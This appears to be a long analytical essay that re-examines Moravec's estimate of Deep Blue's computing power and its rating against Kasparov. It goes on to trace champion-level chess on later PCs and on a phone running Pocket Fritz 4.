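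Moravec's paper gives Deep Blue 256 chips, about half the true number. He may have used a press figure for the earlier version, since Halfhill counted 256 chips in the 1996 machine and 512 in the 1997 one, while the builders give 216 and 480. The mistake does not affect his estimate, because he multiplied by the speed of the whole machine, not by the number of chips. Accounts of the host computer also differ. IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, lists 32 processors, two more than the builders do.

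A hardware problem early in 1997 allows a much lower estimate. A bug and a reduced clock speed held one of the new chips to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed. Hsu says this was about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The PC program must therefore have searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. Burd lists that processor at 7.3, or about 290 MIPS, which works out to 800 to 2,100 instructions per position. At that rate, searching 200 million positions per second would take between 170,000 and 420,000 MIPS. Moravec's figure is 8 to 19 times as high.

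### The thousand-MIPS reading

Leaving out the chess chips, Moravec (1998), in *MIPS and megabytes*, again gives the machine only a thousand MIPS. This is the right figure to ask for if one wants to know what the machine could have done at any task besides chess, but his own conversion gives a higher one. The host had 28 processors running at 120 MHz and two at 135 MHz, and Burd lists these at 5.6 and 6.2 on the Spec-95 integer test:

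(28 × 5.6 + 2 × 6.2) × 40 ≈ 6,800 MIPS

Microprocessor Report's *Chart Watch* (1996) lists 5.5 for the 135 MHz version, which would lower the total to about 6,000 MIPS. Moravec doesn't show how he reached 1,000 MIPS, which is less than the combined speed of five of the 30 processors.

The host was a respectable supercomputer by floating-point speed. TOP500's *SP P2SC 120 MHz* lists it as 259th among the world's 500 fastest computers in June 1997, with 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second. That speed matters for physics and engineering, but a chess program works almost entirely with integers. Halfhill pointed out that on integer work, one of the host's processors was about as fast as an ordinary 200 MHz Pentium.

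Correcting the host processors' combined speed from 1,000 to 6,800 MIPS changes the chess argument little. At 16,000 instructions per position, the 30 processors together could have searched about 420,000 positions per second, roughly a fifth of what a single chess chip could search.

### Where Deep Blue lands on the chart

The table shows how far each choice moves Deep Blue along the computing-power axis, counted in doublings from the place where Moravec put it.

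| Reading | Positions per second | Instructions per position | MIPS | Doublings from Moravec's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, all chips at peak speed | 1 billion | 40,000 | 40 million | +3.6 |
| Hsu, sustained speed | 200 million | 40,000 | 8 million | +1.3 |
| Moravec | 200 million | 16,000 | 3.2 million | 0 |
| Moravec's rate, match average speed | 126 million | 16,000 | 2 million | −0.7 |
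| Lower end of Hsu's range | 200 million | 10,000 | 2 million | −0.7 |
| Rate of the fastest PC program | 200 million | 800–2,100 | 170,000–420,000 | −4.3 to −2.9 |
| Host processors only, from benchmarks | – | – | 6,800 | −8.9 |
| Host processors only, Moravec | – | – | 1,000 | −11.6 |

The estimates based on Moravec's and Hsu's instruction counts span two doublings of computing power, excluding those that use the peak speed, which the machine never reached. At the chart's average slope of 82 points per doubling, that range equals about 165 rating points. This is tolerable because the chart's ratings may also be off by a hundred points or more.

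Using the rate of the fastest PC program makes a bigger difference. It moves Deep Blue to the left by the equivalent of 240 to 350 rating points, which seems to explain most of its shortfall of more than 400 points below the line. But Deep Thought II was also a special-purpose machine, and its place on the chart depends on the same kind of conversion. Assuming fewer instructions per position would move both machines to the left by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. According to Halfhill's article, the 1991 machine searched 6 to 7 million positions per second, so Deep Blue's 200 million is about a 30-fold increase. This agrees with the five doublings estimated from search depth and doesn't depend on the number of instructions per position.

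If anything, a strict conversion would widen the gap. Deep Thought II had a much simpler evaluation function than Deep Blue's. Its hardware could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, so the team had to handle them in software. Matching Deep Blue's work on one position would therefore take an ordinary computer more instructions than matching Deep Thought II's, and Deep Blue would move further right on the graph with its rating unchanged.

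So the choice of conversion can't much change the shape of the curve among the chess machines. It matters for comparing a chess machine with an ordinary computer, which both the forecast for PC programs and the comparison with the brain require.

### What a general-purpose equivalent measures

Moravec rates chess machines by the smallest ordinary computer that could emulate them, but in the caption to another of his charts, *AI's Sudden Boil*, he rates animals and people by the minimum power that could produce similarly complex behaviour. By the second standard, a computer would only have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, not reproduce the work of its chips. It could therefore be far smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller from Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position.

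The difference matters because the chips did much that no sensible programmer would copy. Their move generator worked out every possible move at once to deliver a single one. Hsu notes that programmers would consider this unacceptable in software, but in a circuit it takes no extra time. To detect a repeated position, the chip compared the board with each of the last 32 positions, while a program looks the position up in a table. One mode of the generator, which helped discard irrelevant moves near the end of a search, would have taken too much computation to be worth including in software.

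The evaluation function raises the same problem on a larger scale. A PC programmer has to judge whether each new feature improves play more than the slowdown harms it. Campbell and colleagues did not face that choice, since a chip took the same time to evaluate a position however many features it recognised. They could include thousands of patterns that a PC programmer would have dropped. Hsu's figure of 40,000 instructions includes the work an ordinary computer would have to do to check for all of them.

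There is also some doubt about the other factor in the calculation, Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so chess programs keep a table of positions they have already searched to avoid repeating the work. The chips had no such table. Hsu had allowed for one in an external circuit, but the team ran out of time to use it. The software that searched the upper plies did have a table, which reduced the waste, but some of the 200 million positions must have been repeats that a good PC program would have skipped.

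All these points suggest that 3.2 million MIPS is too high an estimate for the smallest computer that could have played like Deep Blue. The best evidence that the extra work had some value comes from the faulty chip. Hsu's team played it, running at about the speed of a PC program, against two of the top commercial programs on a Pentium Pro, and it won all ten games. Hsu concluded with about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200 points stronger than those programs in games between machines. The two sides searched at similar speeds, so most of the advantage presumably came from the chess knowledge built into the chip and the way it searched.

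Ten games is a small sample, and Hsu warned against reading the results as a measure of real playing strength, because the chess chips kept exploiting the same weaknesses in their opponents. Still, a 10–0 score would be unlikely if the extra evaluation were useless. We therefore can't just replace 16,000 instructions with 800 and claim that a 170,000 MIPS computer running 1997 PC software would have played as well as Deep Blue. But the score also doesn't show that the additional knowledge required as many instructions as a faithful copy of the chip would need. A programmer might have kept the most useful tenth of the features and lost very little playing strength.

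### Cheap chess chips and general computing power

If 3 million MIPS is a fair measure of what the chips could do, that much power was already cheap in 1998. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at Netrix Corporation, argued this in the same peer commentary where Hanson questioned Moravec's fourth claim. Clemmensen guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip from Altera could do the work of one of Deep Blue's position evaluators. Using Moravec's count of 256 evaluators, he estimated that less than $6,000 of hardware would give a high-end desktop the capability of Deep Blue. With 480 chips the price would be $9,600, which any research group could still afford. Because such chips can be reprogrammed for other tasks, he considered the result a general-purpose machine. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available and that the rest was "merely" a matter of programming.

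Clemmensen's price was probably too low. He did not estimate how many logic gates the task needed, and Hsu's counts for the move generator, evaluation function and repetition detector add up to about 138,000, not counting memory. But chips get cheaper quickly, so a price ten times as high would have delayed Clemmensen's conclusion by only a few years.

Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes has an advantage, and added modems and graphics cards as examples, but he doubted that the advantage lasts. He pointed out that Motorola was leaving the market for hardware modems because ordinary processors of several hundred MIPS could now do the same job in software. Clemmensen replied that this happens repeatedly, and that hardware designers then move on to harder tasks, such as the faster modems that were just arriving.

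A more basic objection, which neither of them raised, is that the figure of 3 million MIPS describes the chips only when they are playing chess. Chess suits fixed wiring very well because the board is small and all 64 squares can be examined at once. In *MIPS and megabytes*, Moravec estimates that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. For chess the ratio was far greater. At 16,000 instructions per position, one chess chip did the work of 32,000 to 40,000 MIPS with 1.5 million transistors, while each of Deep Blue's host processors supplied about 225 MIPS with 15 million transistors. The chess chip therefore did well over a thousand times as much chess work per transistor.

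There is no reason to expect a similar advantage when someone rewires the same silicon for speech or vision. Moravec knew how poorly a program can run on hardware that doesn't suit it. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer built from 4,096 tiny processors in a grid. The program constantly had to move data between two separate grids, and because of the delays it never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

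Hsu expected special-purpose chess hardware to shrink until it fitted in a PC. The 1997 chips were made with a 0.6-micron process that was already out of date, and he had not designed them for speed. With a 0.35-micron process and a new design, he thought one chip could search 30 million positions per second, at least 12 times as many as a 1997 chip, and might be enough to beat the world champion from a desktop or even a laptop. At 0.18 microns, one chip with four chess processors could sustain a higher speed than all of Deep Blue. He was setting up a company to make a consumer version, which he believed could win a formal match as early as 2000.

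At Moravec's rate, seven of the 30-million-position chips would be worth about 3.4 million MIPS at full speed. Burd's fastest 1999 PC processor with a published score, a 733 MHz Pentium III, is worth about 1,400 MIPS by Moravec's conversion. A desktop computer with that processor and the seven chips would have belonged at 1,400 MIPS on a chart of general-purpose computers and at 3.4 million on Moravec's chart of chess machines.

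## How strong Deep Blue was

The 1997 Deep Blue played only six games, all against Kasparov (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Its score gives a performance rating of about 2,850, but with so few games, its true rating could easily be 200 points higher or lower. Chess players still disagree about whether Kasparov was the better player.

### From the first match to the rematch

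Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost the opening game. No reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions before. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and won three and drew two of the remaining five games. The score was level after four games, and he won the last two easily. Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6, which gives it a performance rating of 2,655, 120 points below Kasparov's official rating of 2,775 at the start of that year.

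For the rematch, IBM's team more than doubled the number of chess chips and roughly doubled the search speed. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, thought the added chess knowledge mattered more. He told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that because of it Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996". The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing and chess knowledge from August 1996. According to Sadler's *Deep Blue rediscovered* (2024), the team also wrote software to tune the evaluation function automatically, and display tools that let Benjamin analyse positions with a smaller version of the machine, Deep Blue Jr. The software that divided the search among the processors hardly changed. The team adjusted the weights of positional features between games, so the machine was not exactly the same in all six games of 1997.

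Doubling Deep Blue's speed between the two matches should have added 30 to 80 rating points, depending on the estimate, but its performance rating rose by about 200. Better chess knowledge or luck may explain the rest. Deep Blue scored 33% in the first match and 58% in the second. With so few games, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 41 percentage points, so the results alone don't prove that the machine improved.

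### The six games of 1997

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He had no games by the new machine to study, so he used the first few games of the match to learn how it played. Sadler quotes him as later explaining that this "meant playing more passively than I preferred". The approach worked in game 1, where Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn and won with his advancing pawns. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens came off the board.

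In game 2, Deep Blue won from a closed position, with rows of pawns blocking the pieces, a kind of position computers usually played badly. At move 37, instead of trying to win material with its queen, it played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov no counterplay. Kasparov claimed that only the world's top players could find such a move, and suggested that people might have been helping the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat offer a simpler explanation. The queen move's score dropped during the search, so the machine spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three, and it could search deeply enough to find the reasons for the bishop move. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007) likewise finds no real evidence of human interference.

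Kasparov resigned eight moves later, in a position he could probably have drawn. Moving his queen to e3 would have let him either win back a bishop or give perpetual check. The draw was slightly too deep for Deep Blue to find during the game. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that when C. J. Tan, the head of the IBM team, later gave the machine the queen move, it evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes. Tests with newer programs are less clear. In the Chess.com discussion *Did Kasparov resign too early vs Deep Blue?*, one user played out the position with Stockfish 5 as Black and Houdini 4 as White. The programs drew with 30 minutes each, but White won when each had an hour.

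The next three games ended in draws, and Kasparov had the better position at some point in each. He dominated game 3 until he sacrificed a pawn and the players traded queens. In game 4 he ran short of time and missed at least one win. In game 5 many grandmasters expected him to win, but Deep Blue ignored his advancing pawn, attacked his king and forced a draw by perpetual check.

Game 6 lasted 19 moves and less than an hour. On his seventh move Kasparov pushed a pawn to h6, which The Independent calls a known trap, and Deep Blue sacrificed a knight for a winning attack. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he instead knew the sacrifice was strong but expected the knight to retreat. Either way, one of Deep Blue's two wins came from an opening mistake, so it is weak evidence of the machine's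 strength beyond the opening.

### The performance rating and its error

Sources disagree about Kasparov's rating at the time. The World Chess Federation's list of January 1997, reproduced in Wikipedia's *1997 in chess*, gives 2,795, which was the official figure when the match began. Hsu uses about 2,815, and Schaeffer and Plaat give 2,820, a figure that appears on a later list. With the official rating, the calculation is:

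p = 3.5 / 6 = 0.583

400 · log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58

2,795 + 58 = 2,853

Hsu uses a higher starting figure, which gives the rating of 2,875 that he reports. He warns that the sample is too small to take this rating very seriously. The error can be estimated in three steps.

1. Deep Blue's results were two wins, three draws and a loss, or 1, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.344, so the standard error of the average is 0.344/√6 = 0.140.
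2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Deep Blue's true expected score against Kasparov lay between about 31% and 86%.
3. In rating points, that is from 140 below Kasparov to about 310 above, or from 2,655 to 3,105.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the spread of results behind it was estimated from the same six games. At that spread, it would take about 90 games to cut the margin to 50 points either way. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM refused and dismantled the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017). The performance rating almost exactly matches the one Robinson's rule gives for a machine of Deep Blue's speed, but a result this imprecise would also have been consistent with many other forecasts.

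The table shows how much the rating depends on single results.

| Change to the 1997 results | Deep Blue's score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue draws game 1 | 4 | 2,915 |
| None | 3½ | 2,853 |
| Kasparov draws game 2 | 3 | 2,795 |
| Kasparov draws games 2 and 6 | 2½ | 2,737 |
| Kasparov draws games 2 and 6 and wins game 4 | 2 | 2,675 |

Deep Blue scored 5½ out of 12 against Kasparov across their 1996 and 1997 matches. Treating the two versions of the machine as one player gives a rating of 2,756, with a 95% interval from about 2,590 to 2,910. Combining the matches narrows the interval but probably underrates the improved 1997 machine.

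### Evidence from related machines

Deep Blue's predecessors had played more games, though against weaker opponents. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that Deep Thought scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against International Masters. Its American rating was 2,552, and its performance exceeded 2,600 after it reached full speed in August 1988. An experimental version with six processors lost both games against Kasparov in 1989.

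In 1993 the team took Deep Blue's prototype, which ran parts of its software on Deep Thought II's 14 chips, to Copenhagen for two short matches. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) reports that the prototype beat the Danish national team 3–1 but lost 1½–2½ to the grandmaster Bent Larsen, who was rated 2,540. Its performance rating against Larsen was about 2,450. Campbell blamed the poor start partly on the team, which had limited the search depth in complicated positions for fear that the machine would run out of time. The builders put Deep Thought II at close to 2,600 on the international scale, about 100 points below its place on Moravec's chart.

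The best evidence besides the two Kasparov matches comes from Deep Blue Jr., which ran the new chips on a single workstation. Hsu says it scored better than three to one against the grandmasters on the project, whose average rating was in the high 2500s. He concluded that it was "2700 plus", or among the top ten players in the world. The performance formula gives about 2,770 for a 75% score against those opponents. These were practice games against colleagues, so they deserve less weight than tournament games.

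The full machine would have been stronger than Deep Blue Jr., but not by as much as one would expect from its number of chips. If Deep Blue Jr. was about as efficient as the 24-chip node that the builders timed, the full machine was three to five times as fast, or about two doublings. At 30 to 40 points per doubling, this adds 50 to 100 points and gives Deep Blue a rating between 2,750 and 2,870.

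The single chip's 10–0 result against PC programs was part of a 40-game series in which the chip and Deep Blue Jr. together scored 95%. Hsu estimates that this put them 300 to 500 rating points ahead of the PC programs, but the games belong to a different rating pool, so they can't place the machine on the human scale.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

Each game has one result but dozens of moves, so rating the moves gives a larger sample. Regan did this for both Kasparov matches. He used the chess program Rybka 3 to score essentially every legal move in each position, to a reported depth of 13. He then compared the moves played with a statistical model fitted to thousands of games by players rated from 1,600 to 2,700. This gives an "intrinsic performance rating", the rating of human players who typically choose moves of that quality. He left out each side's first eight moves,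 repeated positions, and positions in which one side was ahead by more than three pawns.

| Match | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Deep Blue's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,915 ± 200 | 2,610 ± 235 | 33% |
| 1997 | 2,850 ± 190 | 2,585 ± 260 | 58% |

The margins are two standard deviations. Deep Blue's 1997 figure, which comes from 205 moves rather than six results, is almost identical to its performance rating. But the same method is far off for 1996, so the 1997 agreement is not good confirmation of it. In 1996, a lead of 305 points predicts a score of 85%, but Deep Blue scored 33% and lost the match. Across both matches, its moves predict a score of about 84%, but it scored 46%.

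The method therefore seems to favour Deep Blue over Kasparov. Regan warns that his ratings really measure similarity to Rybka 3, and Deep Blue, also a searching program, would tend to play more like Rybka than a human does. He also says the ratings measure accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent. Kasparov deliberately chose unfamiliar openings and gave up material for long-term advantages, which may have lowered his accuracy on Rybka's scale while making the games harder for Deep Blue.

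An amateur analysis had the same problem. JBNielsen, in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, ran a later version of Rybka on all 12 games for 30 seconds a move. For the 1996 match, this gave Deep Blue a rating of 2,713 and Kasparov 2,661. Another forum member objected that Deep Blue, as the loser, could not have played better than Kasparov. JBNielsen replied that a tennis player can win a match while losing more games than the opponent, and that Kasparov had played many bad moves in his one loss. This is possible, because a single blunder can decide a well-played game. But both studies used versions of Rybka, so their agreement does little to rule out a shared bias towards computer moves.

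### Whether Kasparov was still the better player

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, calls Kasparov "still a much stronger player than Deep Blue" in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book. He blames Kasparov's loss on bad luck and lost nerves. While preparing for his own match against a computer, Kramnik analysed the 1997 games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop. When a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. Kramnik usually thought Fritz's choice slightly better when the move depended on positional judgement. The book titles its chapter on the two matches "2750".

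The games give this view some support. Kasparov had chances in all three middle draws, resigned a probable draw, and lost the last game in the opening. Soon after the match he wrote that game 2 "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as dejected by the end of game 4, with the score still level.

Schaeffer and Plaat nevertheless regard Deep Blue's play in game 2 as magnificent and its missed draw as a minor flaw. Kasparov made no obvious error before he resigned. Chess strength also includes holding worse positions, which Deep Blue did three times in a row. It includes nerves too, since every human rating reflects games that someone lost under pressure.

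Regan's figures also suggest that nerves weren't the main reason Kasparov lost. If anxiety had ruined his play in 1997, his moves should have been clearly worse than in 1996, when he won comfortably. Regan's ratings of his play in the two matches differ by only 25 points, far less than their margins of error. The blunder in game 6 doesn't affect the comparison, because it came on move 7 and Regan starts counting at move 9. But his method would also miss much of the damage from resigning a drawn position, because a resignation isn't a move.

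Kasparov was also at a disadvantage because he had so little to study. Deep Blue Jr. had played exhibition games around the country, but the full machine had played no public games since its upgrade. During the match, Kasparov demanded printouts of its analysis, and IBM refused. Preparation can matter a great deal against a computer. Hsu gives the example of David Levy, who beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, although the two were of comparable strength, because he knew how to exploit a computer's typical weaknesses. In 1996, Kasparov also did better as he saw more of the machine.

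In 1997 the pattern reversed. Kasparov won the first game, when he knew least about the new machine, but took only 1½ points from the next five. Either the improved evaluation function had removed most of the weaknesses he used to exploit, or he was too shaken to exploit them. The better positions he reached in games 3 to 5 suggest he was learning something, so a longer match might well have favoured him.

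The match result alone is weak evidence of how Deep Blue's strength compared with Kasparov's. Suppose each game consists of two coin tosses worth half a point each, so that equal players draw half their games. Deep Blue would then win a six-game match against an equal opponent about 39% of the time. It would still win about 10% of the time if it were 100 points weaker than Kasparov, and about 4% if it were 150 points weaker. The result makes it unlikely that Kasparov was vastly better, but he could quite possibly have been 50 or 100 points stronger. Most of the evidence would fit a rating for Deep Blue between 2,700 and 2,850. At 2,850 it would have been slightly stronger than Kasparov, and at 2,700 it would still have been among the ten best players in the world.

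### What 150 points would change on the chart

If Deep Blue's true rating was 150 points below its 1997 performance rating, it was about 2,700. That is close to its rating on Moravec's chart, so Moravec did not exaggerate the machine's strength and could have justified plotting it higher.

Rating Deep Blue at 2,853 or 2,703 makes almost no difference to the average gain over the whole forty years. Starting from 800 and spread over 23 doublings of computing power, the gain averages 88 points per doubling with the higher rating and 82 with the lower. The choice matters much more at the end of the curve. Deep Blue searched about five doublings faster than Deep Thought II, which the chart places near 2,700. Each of those doublings added about 30 points if Deep Blue's rating was 2,853, in line with later estimates, and nothing if it was 2,703. If Deep Thought II was really a 2,600 player, as its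 builders thought, the gain per doubling was about 50 points with the higher rating and 20 with the lower.

Neither rating comes close to the 3,100 that Moravec's straight line implies, which only the very top of the 95% interval reaches.

A lower rating would also raise the estimated computing power needed to match Kasparov. At 2,703, Deep Blue would have been 92 points short of his official rating. Closing that gap with speed alone would take 1.1 doublings at the chart's average slope, or about three at 30 points per doubling. Moravec's estimate of 3 million MIPS for champion-level chess would then rise to between 6.5 million and 25 million.

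## Champion-level chess on PCs and phones

In October 2002 a chess program running on an ordinary Intel server drew an eight-game match with the world champion. Four years later a commercial program beat him, and in 2009 a program running on a phone won a tournament ahead of three grandmasters. None of the computers they ran on had more than about a twentieth of the computing power Moravec assigned to Deep Blue.

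### Matches with the champion, 2002 to 2006

In the 2002 match in Bahrain, Kramnik, by then the champion, faced Deep Fritz, the multi-processor version of a program that the German company ChessBase sells to the public. ChessBase says Deep Fritz ran on eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors and searched an average of about 3 million positions per second. A participant in the forum discussion *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?* puts the speed at 3.5 million.

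Kramnik took a 3–1 lead by playing for long-term advantages beyond the program's search. He then blundered in game 5. In game 6 he gave up a piece for an attack, a risky choice because computers defend accurately, and lost again. The match ended 4–4.

There are two ways to estimate the server's power. One starts from the processor. Burd's benchmark for a 733 MHz Pentium III is worth about 1,400 MIPS by Moravec's conversion, and scaling that up to eight processors at 900 MHz gives

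8 × 1,400 × 900/733 ≈ 13,800 MIPS

The other is the method Moravec used for Deep Blue:

3 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 48,000 MIPS

The first figure is the better estimate of what the server could do, because it rests on measurements of the processor. The second is better for comparisons with Deep Blue, because it uses the same method for both machines. The gap between the two figures means that Fritz used about 4,600 instructions per position, well under Moravec's average of 16,000. Deep Blue had 67 times the server's power by the second method, and about 230 times if we compare the processor benchmark with Moravec's 3.2 million MIPS for Deep Blue.

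Kasparov played two such matches in 2003 and drew both. The first, against the Israeli program Deep Junior, ended 3–3. In November he drew 2–2 with X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz that let him view the board through 3D glasses and speak his moves. The program ran on four 2.8 GHz Xeon processors. If a Xeon did as much work per clock cycle as a Pentium III, the four together would have delivered about 21,000 MIPS. That estimate is generous because Intel had designed that generation to run at high clock speeds but do less work per cycle.

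Kramnik lost a rematch with Deep Fritz 4–2 in Bonn, played from 25 November to 5 December 2006, according to *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), from the World Chess Federation (FIDE). A win would have doubled his $500,000 fee, so he had good reason to try. The Washington Times (2006) called his loss in game 2 a "massive mate-in-one oversight" and said the program outplayed him in game 6. It also said Deep Fritz was very good at the quiet manoeuvring positions that Kramnik kept steering for. That approach had won him two games in Bahrain but earned him draws in Bonn.

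A photograph of the program's screen in ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* shows 9.46 million positions per second and an 18-ply search after 28 seconds, with selected lines searched to 53 plies. ChessBase's accounts of the hardware differ. *Thirty years!* describes a server made by Transtec, which is more likely, while *Historical riddle* describes a dual-core Fujitsu Siemens machine with a clock speed of 1.6 megahertz, presumably a misprint for gigahertz. The programming blog Coding Horror reported 4.45 million positions per second on the Fritz benchmark for a new home PC with Intel's Core 2 Duo, so the match computer was about as fast as two good home PCs.

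A speed of 9.46 million positions per second comes to 151,000 MIPS at 16,000 instructions per position, or about 43,000 MIPS at the 4,600 instructions that Fritz seems to have needed in Bahrain. Deep Blue searched 21 times as many positions per second.

Kramnik's rating was about 2,750, so a score of 4 out of 6 gives Deep Fritz a performance rating of 2,870, with a 95% interval from about 2,720 to 3,085. If Kramnik had seen the mate and drawn game 2, the figure would have been 2,808. Like the 1997 match, this match is weak evidence, but the four matches together are stronger evidence than Deep Blue's six games. The programs scored 13 out of 24, with six wins, 14 draws and four losses. Treated as a single player, they were somewhere between 60 points weaker and 125 points stronger than the champions they faced. The programs therefore played at champion level on any reasonable definition, with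 a twentieth of Deep Blue's computing power or less.

Deep Fritz, which beat Kramnik, was not the best program of 2006. Its rival Rybka 2.2 scored 65% in about 650 test games against the single-processor Fritz 10, which puts Rybka more than 100 rating points ahead.

After Bonn, the matches mostly stopped. Engadget's *Computer beats world chess champion, moving on to poker and go* reported that Monty Newborn, one of the match's organisers, thought the result might end interest in developing chess computers further. Development continued, but opponents for the machines became hard to find. The Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, one of the few human tournaments that still admitted a computer, admitted a handheld one.

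### Handheld programs

Early chess programs for palm-sized computers played below master level. ChessBase's survey of them credits Chess Tiger with lifting the Palm organiser from "class player to high expert". Within a few years, the programs were much better. The English program HIARCS, written by Mark Uniacke, beat Chess Tiger 66–7 and Chess Genius 63½–16½, according to results HIARCS published for its Palm version.

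Those scores allow a rough rating of the Palm version of HIARCS. The makers of the two losing programs estimated them at 2,293 and 2,447 on the Swedish engine list, which is explained below. A score of 66–7 implies a lead of 390 points and a score of 63½–16½ implies 234, which gives the Palm version ratings of 2,683 and 2,681, a closer agreement than anyone should expect. HIARCS's makers thought their rivals' estimates were about 100 points too high, which would put the Palm version near 2,580. Either way, a device that fitted in a shirt pocket was playing at about grandmaster level, at least against other pocket devices.

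Its record against people was more uneven. In the 2007 Mercosur Cup, a Pocket Fritz entry came fourth with 5½ out of 10. In the forum thread *Pocket Fritz 3*, pedrox (2008) suspected that ChessBase held the program back from sale because of this result. The company changed the engine to HIARCS 12 for 2008, and the program won the event undefeated with 8 out of 10, according to Chess.com's *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney*. Its opponents' ratings in the final standings average 2,451, which gives a performance rating of 2,692. Williamson, in *Pocket Fritz 4*, gives 2,691.

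### The Mercosur Cup of 2009

The following August, Pocket Fritz 4 entered with the new HIARCS 13 engine, running on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor. It won nine games and drew one, against the grandmaster Diego Valerga in the second round. Two players shared second place, three points behind. According to La Nación, the organisers had for several years given the trophy to the best human because they accepted that the contest was becoming unequal. Carlos Obregón received it this time.

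HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* prints the full table. The ten opponents, three of them grandmasters, were rated from 2,342 to 2,522 and averaged 2,427. The page claims a performance rating of 2,938, the best ever for a handheld device, and notes that this is higher than Kasparov's peak rating. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) repeats the number, but other accounts give 2,898.

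Both figures come from the same 9½ points, and the difference lies in how one converts a percentage into rating points. The logistic formula gives

2,427 + 400 · log₁₀(0.95/0.05) = 2,427 + 511 = 2,938

FIDE calculates performance ratings from a table based on the normal curve rather than from the logistic formula. The two curves are close near 50%, but the normal curve has thinner tails. For a score of 95% the table gives 470 points, so the result is about 2,897, and rounding accounts for the remaining point. The two methods differ by about two points at 76%, 41 at 95%, and more than 100 at 99%. Such a large effect from the choice of curve suggests that the opponents were too weak for a reliable measurement.

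A strong player's expected score against such a field is close to the maximum, whatever their exact strength. The table below treats all ten opponents as rated 2,427 and each game as two coin tosses, as in the estimate for the 1997 match.

| True rating | Expected score out of 10 | Chance of 9½ or better |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 7.3 | 2% |
| 2,650 | 7.8 | 5% |
| 2,700 | 8.3 | 12% |
| 2,795 (Kasparov in 1997) | 8.9 | 35% |
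| 2,938 | 9.5 | 74% |
| 3,100 | 9.8 | 94% |

A player of Kasparov's strength would do this well about one time in three. The result makes a rating below 2,650 unlikely but sets almost no upper limit, because even a player rated 3,400 would draw one game often enough to make this score plausible. One more draw would have lowered the performance rating from 2,938 to 2,809, and with no draws it would have been infinite.

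The phone's results against weaker players may also overstate how well it would do against a champion, and more games against similar opponents would not fix this. A program that never overlooks a short tactic scores heavily against players who do, and a champion overlooks them far less often than a player rated 2,400. Deep Thought may have shown this effect. Its 86% score against International Masters would put it about 315 points above them, but it only broke even with grandmasters, who are typically 100 to 150 points stronger than International Masters. Both samples were small, so this could be chance. Still, nobody has shown that a score against Fusco and Trois, the two lowest finishers the phone beat in Buenos Aires apart from Deysi Cori, predicts a score against Kasparov.

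More evidence brings the estimate down. The 2008 and 2009 events together give a score of 17½ out of 20 against opponents averaging 2,439, a performance rating of 2,777, though the engine changed between them. HIARCS reports that its slightly older version 12.1 reached 2,749 on the Swedish list on a Pocket PC in September 2009, the highest official rating for such a device. La Nación compared the phone to one of the world's fifty best players. A rating between 2,700 and 2,800 fits all of this evidence, and would make the phone roughly as strong as Deep Blue by the lower estimates, and possibly a little weaker than the champion.

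### How much computing power the phone had

Mobilarena's *HTC Touch HD* lists the phone's processor as a 528 MHz Qualcomm MSM7201A. The specification sheet of a sister model, *HTC Touch Pro*, lists the same chip as an ARM11, a design that the British company ARM licensed to many phone makers. ARM measured its processors with Dhrystone, a small standard test program. According to ARM (2002), the results are in the same VAX-based MIPS as Moravec's scale.

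At the 1.25 MIPS per megahertz that ARM specifies for the design, the phone comes to

528 × 1.25 = 660 MIPS

The research firm In-Stat/MDR reported 649 to 743 MIPS at 550 MHz from simulations, or 623 to 713 MIPS at the phone's clock speed. Dhrystone probably overstates a phone's speed at chess, because the whole test fits in the processor's fast memory, while a chess program often has to wait for the slower main memory.

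HIARCS searched about 20,000 positions per second on this phone. Moravec's rule turns that into

20,000 positions × 16,000 instructions = 320 MIPS

The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is good agreement for unrelated methods. If the processor delivered 660 MIPS, HIARCS used about 33,000 instructions per position, twice Moravec's average and close to the 40,000 that Hsu allowed for Deep Blue's chip. This is plausible because HIARCS's author designed it from the start to rely more on chess knowledge than on search depth.

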